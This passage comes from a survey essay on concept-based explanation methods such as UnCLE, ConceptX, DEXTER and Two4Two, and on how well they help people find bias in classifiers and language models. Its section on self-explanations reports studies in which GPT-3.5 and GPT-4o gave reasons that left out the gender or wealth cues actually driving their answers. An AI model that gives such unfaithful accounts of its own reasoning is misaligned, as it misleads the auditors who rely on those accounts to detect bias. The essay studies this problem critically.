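*Interpretable Local Concept-based Explanation with Human Feedback to Predict All-cause Mortality* (Elshawi and Al-Mallah, 2022) applies LORE's counterfactual search to concepts. Its method, CLEF, explains models that use medical records to predict a patient's risk of death. CLEF proposes columns from the table of records that might belong to a concept such as "hypertension", and a clinician accepts or rejects each one. It then fits a four-level decision tree to the concepts and looks for the path with the fewest unmet conditions that leads to the opposite prediction. Elshawi and Al-Mallah simulated the clinician's answers in their experiments.

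In their example, the model predicts a high risk for a patient with hypertension, obesity and dyslipidaemia (abnormal levels of fat in the blood). The counterfactual is the same patient without dyslipidaemia, whose risk would be low. But a concept counts as present if any of its columns is positive, and the clinician's definitions of obesity and dyslipidaemia both include a body mass index over 30. A patient above that limit has both concepts, so the smallest change in concepts, such as removing only dyslipidaemia, can describe a patient who could not exist.

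### Running LORE on a film review

LIME, Kernel SHAP (a way of estimating SHAP scores), Anchors and LORE usually explain texts or pictures in terms of words or patches. In *ConLUX*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2024) replaced these with concepts and left the rest of each method almost unchanged. They renamed their system UnCLE in a February 2026 revision.

For texts, a large language model proposes a list of concepts. The software then selects which concepts should be present, a language model writes a text to match, and the model being explained classifies it. In one of the paper's examples, a sentiment model classifies a film review as negative. LIME gives high scores to the words "however" and "falls", while the concept version attributes the result mainly to the review's comments on the film's emotional impact, direction and script.

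Suppose that someone writes, "The plot drags and I had to read subtitles for two hours, but the photography is beautiful." A sentiment model labels the review negative, and the language model lists three concepts: a dull plot, subtitles and beautiful photography. With so few concepts, the software can try all eight combinations (the results are invented):

| Plot | Subtitles | Photography | Label |
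|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | Mentioned | Praised | Negative (as in the original) |
| Dull | Mentioned | Not praised | Negative |
| Dull | Not mentioned | Praised | Positive |
| Dull | Not mentioned | Not praised | Negative |
| Not dull | Either | Either | Positive |

LORE could fit this tree:

- Is the plot dull? If not, positive.
- If it is, does the review mention subtitles? If so, negative.
- If it doesn't, does it praise the photography? If so, positive. If not, negative.

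The original review follows the first two tests to "negative", so the rule is that a review is classified as negative if it mentions a dull plot and subtitles. The review fails one condition on each of the two paths to "positive", which gives two counterfactuals. It would be classified as positive if the plot weren't dull, or if it didn't mention subtitles. The second counterfactual shows a bias, since subtitles have no bearing on whether the reviewer liked the film.

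The other methods would present the same eight results differently. The LIME scores here give all eight versions equal weight, and the Kernel SHAP scores start from a review with none of the three concepts.

| Method | Explanation of "negative" |
|---|---|
| LIME | Dull plot +0.75, subtitles +0.25, photography −0.25 |
| Kernel SHAP | Dull plot +0.83, subtitles +0.33, photography −0.17 |
| Anchors | A dull plot and subtitles are enough for "negative" |
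| LORE | The same rule, and two changes that would give "positive" |

All four methods include subtitles in their explanations, but LIME and Kernel SHAP make them look like a minor factor. Only LORE also shows that removing the subtitles would reverse the label.

### Objects as concepts

For images, UnCLE uses the Segment Anything Model, a pretrained network that outlines objects. The 2024 version covered the objects, as LIME does with patches, and the 2026 version uses an image generator to replace them with background. These concepts are still image regions, but Liu and colleagues also demonstrate a variant that changes attributes such as colour.

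Explanations based on objects are easier to read but not always more informative. One picture shows a pickup truck in front of a house. According to ordinary LORE, covering some grass, the house and the truck's side window would change the label to "half track". According to the concept version, covering the truck would change it to "bison". Liu and colleagues consider the second explanation more user-friendly. But almost any working network would stop labeling the picture "pickup" if the truck were covered, so the explanation is little help in judging whether this network also relied on the house.

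Another of their examples comes closer to finding a bias. A network labelled a picture "punching bag", and the concept version of LIME gave high scores to both the bag and a child in the picture. Liu and colleagues suggest that this would show users that the network was not working perfectly.

### Edits that change too much, and concepts missing from the list

The counterfactual about subtitles depends on how the language model rewrites the review. If it removed the mention of subtitles but also softened "the plot drags" to "the plot takes its time", the milder wording might have changed the label, and LORE would wrongly attribute the change to the subtitles.

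UnCLE's published prompt calls for a sentence similar to a given one, but it has slots only for the concepts and a description of the dataset, not for the original text. The language model has to write a new sentence of 5 to 20 words that fits the concepts, so everything else about the review can change.

Liu and colleagues checked whether the edited inputs matched the requested concepts and report an accuracy of 96.8%. Shortening the prompt lowered the accuracy on texts by little more than one percentage point. Other language models and another image generator gave similar results. These checks cover only the concepts on the list, so they would miss a change of tone if tone was not listed.

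An incomplete list can hide a bias completely. Suppose the language model had listed only the plot and the photography, and every rewritten review still mentioned subtitles. The sentiment model would rate every version with a dull plot negative and every other version positive. LORE's tree would need only one test, for a dull plot, to agree with the sentiment model on every version. The explanation would look sensible and have perfect fidelity, but it would not reveal the bias about subtitles.

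The language model may well leave out such a cue. In the 2024 version, the first prompt asks it, as an expert on film reviews, from which perspectives one can evaluate a film. That question calls for criteria that should matter, which excludes biases. But a second prompt shows some labelled examples and asks for concepts that help classify them, so an unexpected cue could still get onto the list if the language model noticed it.

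To test the effect of missing concepts, Liu and colleagues removed a random share of them while explaining an image classifier, and UnCLE lost less fidelity than other concept-based methods. But random removal affects mostly ordinary concepts, which is different from always missing the one that causes a bias. In another test, adding a concept that overlapped with an existing one lowered fidelity from 92.6% to 91.9%.

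An analyst who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can supply that cue as a concept. *CAVLI*, by Shukla, Bharati and Turk, combines TCAV with LIME to test such concepts. It hides random sets of patches in a picture and fits two weighted sums, one to the model's output and one to its sensitivity to the concept. It then measures how well the two sets of weights agree across the patches and multiplies this by the model's sensitivity to the concept in that picture. A high score suggests that the model relied on the parts of the picture that it associates with the concept.

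Shukla and colleagues tried CAVLI on a smile detector trained on photographs in which smiling was correlated with being a woman. The average score was 0.013 for smiling women and 0.004 for smiling men. The higher score for women fits the planted bias, but both scores are tiny compared with the 0.17 to 0.45 that "stripes" received for zebras. Without scores from an unbiased smile detector, it is hard to tell whether the difference means anything. Shukla and colleagues left user studies to future work.

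### What the 56.8% gain measures

Liu and colleagues report that concepts improved the fidelity of the four methods by 56.8% on average. They don't give a formula, but the figure must be a relative gain, because the average gains in percentage points are much smaller:

| Method | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | Coverage +11.2 | Precision +13.0 |
| LORE | Coverage +9.5 | Precision +10.6 |
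| LIME | Fall in probability +16.4 | Labels unchanged −14.8 |
| Kernel SHAP | Fall in probability +15.1 | Labels unchanged −13.8 |

Coverage is the share of altered inputs to which a rule applies, and precision is how often the rule is right about them. In the film example, the rule "dull plot and subtitles" applies to two of the eight versions and is right about both, so it has 25% coverage and 100% precision. The rule "dull plot" alone would have 50% coverage and 75% precision. For LIME and Kernel SHAP, Liu and colleagues removed the most important parts of each input and recorded how far the probability of the original label fell and how often the label stayed the same.

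Relative gains can look very large when the starting value is low. For one model of film reviews, the coverage of Anchors rose from 3.9% to 24.5%, which is a gain of about 21 percentage points but a relative gain of more than 500%. The 2024 version reported relative gains of about 48% for LIME and Kernel SHAP, 82% for Anchors and 150% for LORE.

The improvement is probably real for Anchors and LORE, because Liu and colleagues compared the versions on inputs with hidden words or patches, which should have favored the ordinary methods. The results for LIME and Kernel SHAP are weaker evidence, because the researchers removed equal percentages of parts, and objects can be much larger than patches. The versions with concepts were also slower. LIME took about 12 seconds per picture instead of 2, and LORE took 13 instead of 7.

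### Eighteen students who followed the explanations

For the 2026 version, Liu and colleagues recruited 18 graduate students who had experience with machine learning but were not experts in explaining it. The students compared UnCLE's rules with the scores that EAC, another concept-based method, gives to each object in a picture.

In each test, a student saw a photograph, the label that an image classifier had given it, and one explanation. The student then looked at five edited versions of the photograph. In the first task, the student predicted whether the classifier would give each version the same label, and the explanation was either an anchor or EAC's scores. In the second, the student predicted whether the label would change, and the explanation was either LORE's counterfactuals or EAC's scores. Each task had ten tests.

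| Task | Explanation | Answered "yes" | "Yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label? | EAC's scores | 57.0% | 63.9% |
| Same label? | Anchors on concepts | 60.0% | 72.0% |
| Different label? | EAC's scores | 29.3% | 82.8% |
| Different label? | LORE on concepts | 36.1% | 97.0% |

Students did better with the rules on both tasks, but the rules nearly gave them the answer. In the form with LORE's counterfactuals, students read that the classifier would choose another label if the highlighted area changed, so they only had to check whether it had. With EAC, they had to judge for themselves whether the missing objects had high enough scores to matter. The published results don't include how many "no" answers were right, and "no" was also the answer for students who couldn't decide.

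Liu and colleagues tested the students with a deliberately counter-intuitive explanation and kept only those who followed it. This ensured that the answers came from the explanations and not from the students' own ideas about the pictures, but it also means the results show how well a rule works for people who trust it. Someone looking for a bias needs to question an explanation, for example by asking whether the list of concepts is missing something.

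The study compared rules with scores, but it did not test whether concepts helped, because both methods used objects as concepts. All participants were experts, and every group saw explanations. The classifier had no planted bias, and the study did not ask participants what the classifier relied on.

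## ConceptX and DEXTER, which put the cause of a biased output into words

With heatmaps, trees and rules, the reader has to work out whether a model relied on something it shouldn't have. ConceptX and DEXTER come closer to stating the cause. ConceptX picks out the words in a prompt that most influenced a language model's answer, and DEXTER writes a report on what an image classifier relies on. But neither method's evaluation shows that people can use it to find a bias. The test of ConceptX on gender bias had no participants, and the 100 people who rated DEXTER's reports knew beforehand whether the classifier was biased.

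### Scoring the words of a prompt

UnCLE brought concepts to LIME and SHAP for classifiers, which output a label. A chatbot outputs text, and two passages can mean the same thing in different words. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) therefore scores the parts of a prompt by how much they affect the meaning of the answer.

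In ConceptX, a "concept" is a single word that carries a lot of meaning. The software drops words such as "the" and "of", looks up the rest in ConceptNet, a database of links between words and ideas, and ranks them by their number of links. It usually keeps all of them. It then makes altered versions of the prompt by deleting some of the concepts, replacing them with their opposites, or having GPT-4o mini supply neutral substitutes, such as "individual" for "leader". Deleting words often leaves an ungrammatical prompt, which can produce erratic answers.

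The language model under study answers each version, and a second network turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. ConceptX compares this with the embedding of a target text *t*:

$$v(S)=\cos\bigl(\mathrm{Emb}(f(S)),\,\mathrm{Emb}(t)\bigr)$$

Here *S* is the set of concepts left in the prompt and *f*(*S*) is the answer. The similarity is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows. The target can be the model's original answer, a reference text, or an "aspect" such as the word "woman". A concept's attribution is the average similarity for the prompt versions that contain it, minus the average for those that don't.

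To test the method, Amara and colleagues built GenderBias, a set of 240 prompts that combine a neutral instruction with "You are a woman" or "You are a man". One of them is "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO." Suppose that ConceptX keeps "woman", "describe" and "CEO", replaces one at a time, and compares the answers with the aspect "woman" (the replacements and similarities are invented):

| Prompt | Similarity of the answer to "woman" |
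|---|---|
| You are a person. Describe an ideal CEO. | 0.10 |
| You are a woman. Mention an ideal CEO. | 0.40 |
| You are a woman. Describe an ideal individual. | 0.40 |

The two prompts with "woman" average 0.40 and the one without it scores 0.10, so "woman" gets 0.30. The other two words get −0.15 each, even though replacing them made no difference, because every prompt that lacks one of them still contains "woman". When its budget allows, ConceptX also tests versions with several words replaced, which reduces this distortion.

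The attribution shows that the word "woman" changed the answer, but not whether the change was objectionable. An answer that merely calls the CEO "she" could be as similar to "woman" as one full of stereotypes. ConceptX can instead measure how close each answer is to a reference text, which can be a more specific target. For this prompt, GPT-4o mini wrote the reference text, a deliberately stereotyped answer in which the CEO "should always prioritize her appearance".

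### A known answer in place of participants

Amara and colleagues call their test on GenderBias a "human-based evaluation", but they describe no participants who judged the explanations or looked for a bias. The researchers treated "woman" or "man" as the correct answer and recorded how high each method ranked it. For all three language models, ConceptX ranked the word first or second in over 50% of cases. TokenSHAP, a similar method that scores every token (a word or piece of a word), did so in under 10%. ConceptX ranked the word first nearly twice as often when it targeted the aspect as when it targeted the model's original answer.

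Part of this lead probably comes from ranking fewer words. The CEO prompt has eight words, but only three or four that ConceptX might count as concepts. Two random picks from those would include "woman" at least half the time. In a longer prompt with seven such words, the chance would be 29%. The study's random baseline gave random scores to all the tokens. Giving them only to the words that ConceptX keeps would have shown how much its calculations add beyond that selection. TokenSHAP's result is poor even for a method that ranks all eight words, since two random picks from the eight would include "woman" a quarter of the time.

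The best version also needs an analyst who already suspects a gender bias and supplies "woman" as the target. GenderBias always states the person's sex with a noun, but if a prompt described an applicant only as "she", ConceptX would probably never score the word, because its candidate words leave out pronouns. Amara and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with words such as "not".

### DEXTER writes a report from generated pictures

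*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) explains image classifiers, which have no prompt to take apart. It generates pictures that the classifier assigns to a class, then has a language model describe what they share. The method doesn't need the classifier's training data.

DEXTER starts from a sentence with gaps, such as "a picture of a … with … and …". BERT, an older language model, fills in the gaps, and the image generator Stable Diffusion draws the result. The classifier then gives the picture a probability *p* of belonging to the class under study. To minimise −log *p*, DEXTER adjusts a short list of numbers in front of the sentence, which steers BERT's choice of words. Because the signal from the classifier is weak by the time it reaches BERT, DEXTER also rewards BERT for choosing the words that have worked best on average so far.

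DEXTER collects 50 pictures that the classifier assigns to the class, over as many as 5,000 rounds. GPT-4o mini describes each picture in a sentence. A second instance reads the descriptions and writes a report, which must end by stating whether the class is biased.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested the reports on two classifiers that sorted faces by age, into 20–29 and 50–59. They trained one on equal numbers of men and women. They trained the other on more men than women in the younger group and more women than men in the older group, so that it could use sex as a shortcut to age.

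The report on the biased classifier's younger group lists three possible biases: light and medium brown skin, idealised facial features and, last, the planted bias, which it describes as a "slight focus" on men. The instructions for describing a person asked for ethnicity and age but not sex, which may have moved skin colour higher on the list. A non-expert who read this report would learn that sex might matter, but would have no reason to suspect it more than the other two.

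The report on the older group notes that the faces are mostly women and that many look too young. It attributes this to social standards that equate youth with attractiveness. A simpler explanation is that a classifier using sex as a shortcut would put some young women in the older group. If so, the pictures were better evidence of the planted bias than the report was.

The reports on the balanced classifier contained no finding of significant bias for the younger group or of inherent bias for the older group, though the report on the older group still included a warning about a predominance of serious faces.

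### A hundred readers who already knew the answer

Carnemolla and colleagues recruited 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them all four reports. In each question, the workers first read whether the classifier's training pictures contained a gender bias, then rated from 1 to 5 how accurately the report identified its presence or absence. GPT-4 also rated the reports.

| Report | Average rating by people | Average rating by GPT-4 |
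|---|---|---|
| Ages 20–29, biased classifier | 4.20 | 4.29 |
| Ages 20–29, balanced classifier | 3.89 | 4.80 |
| Ages 50–59, biased classifier | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Ages 50–59, balanced classifier | 3.88 | 4.19 |

The workers only had to check whether a report agreed with what they had just read, so the ratings don't measure whether people can detect or identify a bias. They gave the highest average rating to the report that mentions men last. Readers who know that the bias concerns sex will notice that mention, but others could just as easily conclude that it concerns skin colour.

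The workers also had no other explanation to compare with the reports. An earlier part of the study compared DEXTER's pictures with those of another method, DiffExplainer, but only on how well they matched the regions in a heatmap. A simple control would have been to show some workers the wrong report, for example the one on the balanced classifier with a statement that the classifier was biased. Without such a control, we can't tell how much of a rating of 4 reflects the report's content and how much reflects its confident, orderly prose.

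To find out whether DEXTER helps non-experts, a study would have to ask participants what the classifier relied on without telling them the answer. It would also need a comparison group who saw only the faces and the classifier's labels. That group might do well, since a few young women labeled "50–59" would be a strong hint.

Carnemolla and colleagues also compared each report with one that the same language model wrote from real training pictures. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the pairs scored between 0.85 and 0.92. But all the reports follow the same template and discuss the same kind of classifier, so even reports with opposite verdicts might score highly. The researchers don't give the similarity between reports on the biased and balanced classifiers.

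Another test checked whether the reports mention things that affect the classifier. For 30 ImageNet classes, the researchers took the most prominent visual cue from DEXTER's report and added it to the prompt "a picture of a [class name]". On average, the share of generated pictures that the classifier assigned to the class rose from 65% to 81%. It rose for 20 classes, fell for three and stayed the same for seven, which were already at 100%. The largest fall was for "rifle", where adding "individuals in dark clothing" lowered the share by 17 percentage points.

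These gains are evidence that the reports are not simply made up, but the cue may also have helped Stable Diffusion draw the object. The classifier recognised a hockey puck in none of the 100 pictures made with the plain prompt, and in 79 of those made with the cue. Testing the classifier on pictures that contained the cue without the object would have separated the two effects.

### Asking the model for its own reasons

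A language model can explain its own answers in words, which would make methods like ConceptX unnecessary if the explanations were reliable. Amara and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for the word most responsible for the sentiment of a film review. Removing that word changed the sentiment score by 0.40 on average, compared with 0.29 for the word that ConceptX chose. The score came from a separate classifier, so the test shows that GPT-4o mini can recognise emotional words, but not that it can report what influenced its own answers.

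In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and left everything else the same, it still chose the woman 70% of the time, though she was now the older candidate and had the other set of skills. Its explanations often cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

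Matton and colleagues give each concept in a question two numbers. The causal effect measures how much the model's answers change when someone edits the concept:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|V'|}\sum_{c'\in V'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\bigr)$$

Here *x* is the question, *V′* is the set of alternative values for the concept *C*, and *P*(*Y* | *x*) gives the probability of each answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*_KL, is 0 if the edit leaves these probabilities unchanged and grows as they move apart. For the nursing example, with the swap as the only edit, it is

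$$0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.26}+0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.74}\approx 0.42$$

The explanation-implied effect is the share of the model's explanations, pooled across the original and edited questions, that imply the concept influenced the answer. In this example, it is 0 for gender.

The researchers applied these measures to 30 questions from a benchmark of social bias and collected 50 responses to each version of a question. GPT-4o listed the concepts, edited the questions and judged which concepts each explanation presented as influential. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man have signed up to help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven temperature. The model has to choose which man is generally incompetent or answer "undetermined".

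| Concept | GPT-3.5: causal | GPT-3.5: implied | GPT-4o: causal | GPT-4o: implied | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: causal | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The men's wealth had by far the largest effect on GPT-4o, but none of its explanations implied this. They all cited what the men were doing, which had little effect. Someone who relied on these explanations to look for a bias would have concluded that wealth had no effect.

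The hidden influence was sometimes something other than prejudice against the poorer man. All three models almost always answered "undetermined" to the original question, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o gave its ambiguity as the reason. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, the GPT models often chose the man who asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently made them more cautious, probably because of safety training. GPT-3.5 also showed a social bias that runs against the usual stereotype. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth, it was more than twice as likely to choose the man who asked for help if he was rich than if he was poor.

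Matton and colleagues define an explanation's faithfulness as the correlation between the two effects across concepts. On the bake-sale question, GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth. A model can therefore score high even when its explanations leave out a bias, and an auditor would learn more from the separate effects. Over all 30 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the uncertainty intervals overlap so much that this ranking could easily change with other questions. Asking the models to avoid stereotypes did not make their explanations more faithful.

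### Newer models and better self-explanations

Those three models date from 2024 or earlier. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports results for newer ones. Other language models read a model's explanation and used it to help predict the model's answers to altered questions. About 7% of the explanations from leading models misled every reader into a wrong prediction, compared with about 15% for two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma 3 1B. These figures exclude explanations that misled only some readers. The researchers found that most failures came from difficulty describing the reasoning, not from an attempt to hide social bias. But faithfulness was lowest on a set of moral dilemmas, so self-explanations may be least reliable on some of the questions where people most want to check for bias.

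Luo (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that didn't. GPT-4o's explanations of the bake-sale answers had both faults. On two datasets and with several families of models, Luo's method made explanations more faithful than asking the model to be faithful did. The method doesn't require access to a model's internal values, so outsiders could use it on commercial chatbots.

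A model can also describe a change to its input that would alter its answer. This is easier to check than a list of reasons because anyone can make the change and run the model again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) judges such descriptions by whether the edit changes the model's prediction, how small it is, and whether it affects words that people consider relevant. The last criterion doesn't suit a search for bias, because if a model relied on an applicant's sex, the most informative edit would change a word that people consider irrelevant.

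None of these studies tested whether people could identify a bias from a model's own explanation. People could check for bias related to a person's sex or wealth without any explanation, by changing that detail and comparing the model's answers, as Matton and colleagues did.

### Can a language model write the edited text?

Matton and colleagues' estimates of causal effects depend on GPT-4o changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. They found that its edits were generally good but contained occasional errors. They also acknowledge that the method can fail when concepts are correlated.

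In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) show that such edits do poorly when one concept affects others. They built three sets of invented texts: CVs, symptom descriptions, and interviews with nurses about workplace violence. A causal graph with explicit formulas determines the facts in each text. In the CVs, for example, gender influences education and work experience, which influence the applicant's quality. GPT-4o then writes the text from these facts, a fixed persona and a fixed template, with randomness switched off.

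To produce a counterfactual CV, the researchers changed the applicant's gender, used formulas to recalculate everything that depends on it, and had GPT-4o write the CV again. The reference effect is the difference between a model's outputs for the two CVs. They then tested whether explanation methods could estimate this effect without the formulas. In one method, a language model edits the original text. In another, called matching, software finds the most similar existing text that has the new value.

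Toker and colleagues measured how often each method ranked the effects of two changes in the right order. Edits by a language model scored 0.49, about the same as guessing, while the best matching method scored 0.74. These edits had done well on an earlier benchmark where people wrote the reference texts, which Toker and colleagues attribute to people and language models editing in much the same way.

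GPT-4o may still have swapped the two nurses' sexes correctly despite this result. Matton and colleagues wanted everything else to stay the same, so GPT-4o did not have to guess how a different sex would have affected a candidate's career. But such a swap can miss indirect bias. A hiring model that marks down graduates of women's colleges might not react when "she" becomes "he" and the college stays on the CV.

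LIBERTy also lets researchers compare models. Toker and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o reacts less to demographic details because of its safety training. It did react less to gender than the other four models on the CVs, but it reacted more to race than any of them on the interviews about violence, so a good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

Fluent edits can improve attributions in simpler cases. LIME deletes words, turning "The movie was bad" into something like "movie bad", and a classifier's response to broken text may be a poor guide to how it treats normal text. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead has Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill the gaps, with the other words kept exactly as they were. Half of the 20 versions are meant to keep the classifier's label, and half are meant to change it.

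Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 short texts and checked whether it gave higher scores to the words people marked as important. A random ranking would score 0.5 on this test.

| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe (free paraphrases) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM did best on all three kinds of text, so keeping the unedited words fixed probably helps. The score also depends on which language model writes the text. On film reviews, it fell from 0.681 to 0.578 when GPT-4.1 replaced Claude. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the hate-speech examples, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

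These scores, though, measure agreement with people, not fidelity to the classifier. A faithful explanation of a biased classifier would therefore score lower, as with heatmaps judged against an object's outline. The researchers also used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly.

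## The Two4Two experiment, which set concepts and counterfactuals against plain examples

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) trained a network on pictures of artificial animals, measured which attributes it used, and asked people to judge whether it used them. The study in which 34 volunteers judged region-tree heatmaps had no such direct measurement, and it also lacked an input-output baseline. Here the baseline was a plain grid of pictures sorted by the network's output, and people who saw it were right 81% of the time. Those who saw counterfactuals were right 85% of the time, which was not a significant improvement, and those who saw concepts were right 32% of the time.

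The researchers had a practical reason to take the plain grid seriously. Twitter users had discovered, just by looking at the results, that the site's program for cropping pictures favoured white people over people of colour.

### Peeky and Stretchy

With photographs, people bring their own ideas about what a model ought to use. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021), which introduced an early version of the dataset, mentions an experiment with pictures of horses in which some participants started reasoning about riding equipment. The researchers therefore invented two animals.

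Peeky and Stretchy each consist of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs always stretches outwards. The other pair slides along the spine, mostly inwards in Peeky and outwards in Stretchy. A number from 0 to 1 gives the sliding pair's position. Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies have values from 0.48. Between 0.48 and 0.52, a picture is equally likely to show either animal, so a network that uses only the legs can do no better than chance in that range. The software can also vary the animal's colour and the background colour (both from red to blue), the shape of the blocks (from cubes to spheres), and the animal's posture and place in the picture.

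The researchers linked two of these attributes to the type of animal:

| Leg position | Shape of the blocks | Colour of the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly Peeky (up to 0.45) | Mostly cubic | Increasingly random away from the middle |
| Ambiguous (0.48 to 0.52) | Random | Peekies bluer, Stretchies redder |
| Clearly Stretchy (from 0.55) | Mostly round | Increasingly random away from the middle |

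Shape correlates with the animal in most pictures, so people can see the pattern, but it adds no information for the network beyond what the legs provide. Colour helps the network in exactly those pictures where the legs don't identify the animal, but most pictures show little or no colour pattern, which makes this bias harder for people to see. Background and posture are unrelated to the animal.

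### Changing one attribute at a time

Sixt and colleagues measured what the network had learned from these patterns by redrawing pictures with one attribute changed and running the network on both versions. The network outputs a single number, the logit, whose sign determines whether the answer is Peeky or Stretchy.

| Attribute changed | Answers that flipped | Median change in output | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
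| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Animal's colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Bending of the spine | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Rotation (yaw) | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The figure for the legs is close to the expected maximum, because a random new leg position belongs to the same animal about half the time.

R² is the share of the variation in the output change that a straight line can predict from the attribute change. If making an animal redder by a certain amount always raises the output by 1, and making it bluer by the same amount always lowers it by 1, R² is 1. If the same change of background raises the output by 0.5 in half the pictures and lowers it by 0.5 in the other half, R² is 0, even though the output changed every time. The first two columns of figures show how much an attribute matters, and R² shows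 whether it changes the output in a consistent direction.

Without R², shape would look no more important than posture. Changing the shape flipped only slightly more answers than bending or rotating the animal, and it moved the output less. Sixt and colleagues counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. That classification makes sense when looking for biases, since a bias favours one answer consistently. But they asked participants how relevant each attribute was "for the system", and a participant could reasonably answer that posture was relevant.

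R² can also miss a consistent effect that doesn't follow a straight line. If the network had been more likely to predict Stretchy whenever the animal stood side-on, facing either way, R² for rotation could still have been close to 0. Nothing in the training pictures would have trained the network to do this, though.

### Running the network backwards

The counterfactuals came from the classifier itself, an invertible neural network that classified 96.7% of new pictures correctly. An invertible network turns a picture *x* into a list of features *z* = φ(*x*) without losing any information, so running it in reverse turns the features back into the picture. Nobody can recover the picture from an ordinary image network's internal values, because that kind of network discards information.

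The last step of the classifier is a weighted sum of the features, *f*(*x*) = *w*ᵀ*z* + *b*. The quickest way to raise the sum is to move the features in the direction of the weights *w*. Sixt and colleagues add a multiple α of the weights and run the network backwards:

$$\tilde{x}=\varphi^{-1}(z+\alpha w),\qquad f(\tilde{x})-f(x)=\alpha\,w^{\top}w$$

Suppose there are only two features, with weights (2, 1) and *b* = 0, and that negative outputs mean Peeky and positive outputs mean Stretchy. A picture with features (−1, 0.5) gets an output of −1.5. Since *w*ᵀ*w* is 5, setting α to 0.6 raises the output by 3, to +1.5. The new features are (0.2, 1.1). Running the network in reverse produces a picture of a Stretchy with these features.

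Unlike in UnCLE, the network that classifies the picture also generates the counterfactual, so there is no second model to introduce errors. But the method works only for invertible networks, and most image classifiers are not invertible. *ECINN* (2021) describes a similar method that also produces a heatmap of the differences between the original and altered pictures, combining a counterfactual with something very like an attribution.

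### Three displays of 50 pictures

Each participant in the main study saw one display, with 50 pictures in ten rows of five.

The input-output baseline was a grid of ordinary pictures. Its five columns ran from "very certain" for one animal, through "unsure", to "very certain" for the other. Someone looking for a bias could scan down a column to see what its pictures had in common, then compare the columns.

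The counterfactual display had the same columns, but each row showed five versions of one animal, each altered to produce its column's output. Along a row, participants could see the legs slide, the blocks become rounder and the colour change. The row did not include the unaltered picture.

Sixt and colleagues produced the concepts with an adapted version of ICE, the method TreeICE builds on. They used a factorisation that allows negative numbers, because this network's activations include them, and the concepts may therefore have matched separate parts of the animal less well. They extracted ten concepts from a layer about halfway through the classifier and kept the five that correlated most with its output. They showed each concept as two rows of example pictures, with highlights where the concept appeared.

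Those correlations were weak, between 0.21 and 0.34. Squaring them shows that each concept could account for only about 4% to 12% of the variation in the output. The researchers left the rows without "Peeky" or "Stretchy" labels because a row for one animal would have included some pictures of the other. People in this group therefore had no columns showing how the network's answer changed, unlike the other two groups.

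### The participants and their task

Sixt and colleagues recruited people online who spoke fluent English and had an academic degree, and describe them as lay participants. For the main study, they registered a plan to ask about machine learning experience and compare results by level of experience. The paper doesn't report this comparison, so some participants may have had training.

All participants watched three short videos about the animals, machine learning and the display they would use. Anyone who failed the same comprehension test twice had to leave. The rest then rated five attributes as relevant or irrelevant and gave a written reason for each answer. They earned a £0.40 bonus for each correct answer.

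This is easier than identification, because the question already names the colour. The two irrelevant attributes partly make up for this, because people who agree to everything get them wrong. A participant would score 60% by answering "relevant" five times, or by ignoring the display and answering that only the legs matter, which anyone could guess from the first video.

A pilot study tested the grid alone on 50 people to check that it left room for improvement. Among the 43 whose answers counted, 86% recognised that the legs were relevant but only 49% recognised that the colour was (p < 0.0001). The shape bias was not significantly harder to find than the legs (p = 0.30).

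For the main study, the researchers collected 80 responses per display, then excluded people whose written reasons showed that they had copied their answers or badly misunderstood the task. They removed 9 people from the grid group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group. If the displays confused some of these people, the exclusions made counterfactuals and concepts look better than they were.

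### Results by attribute

The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Attribute | Correct answer | Grid, pre-study (43 people) | Grid (71) | Counterfactuals (62) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
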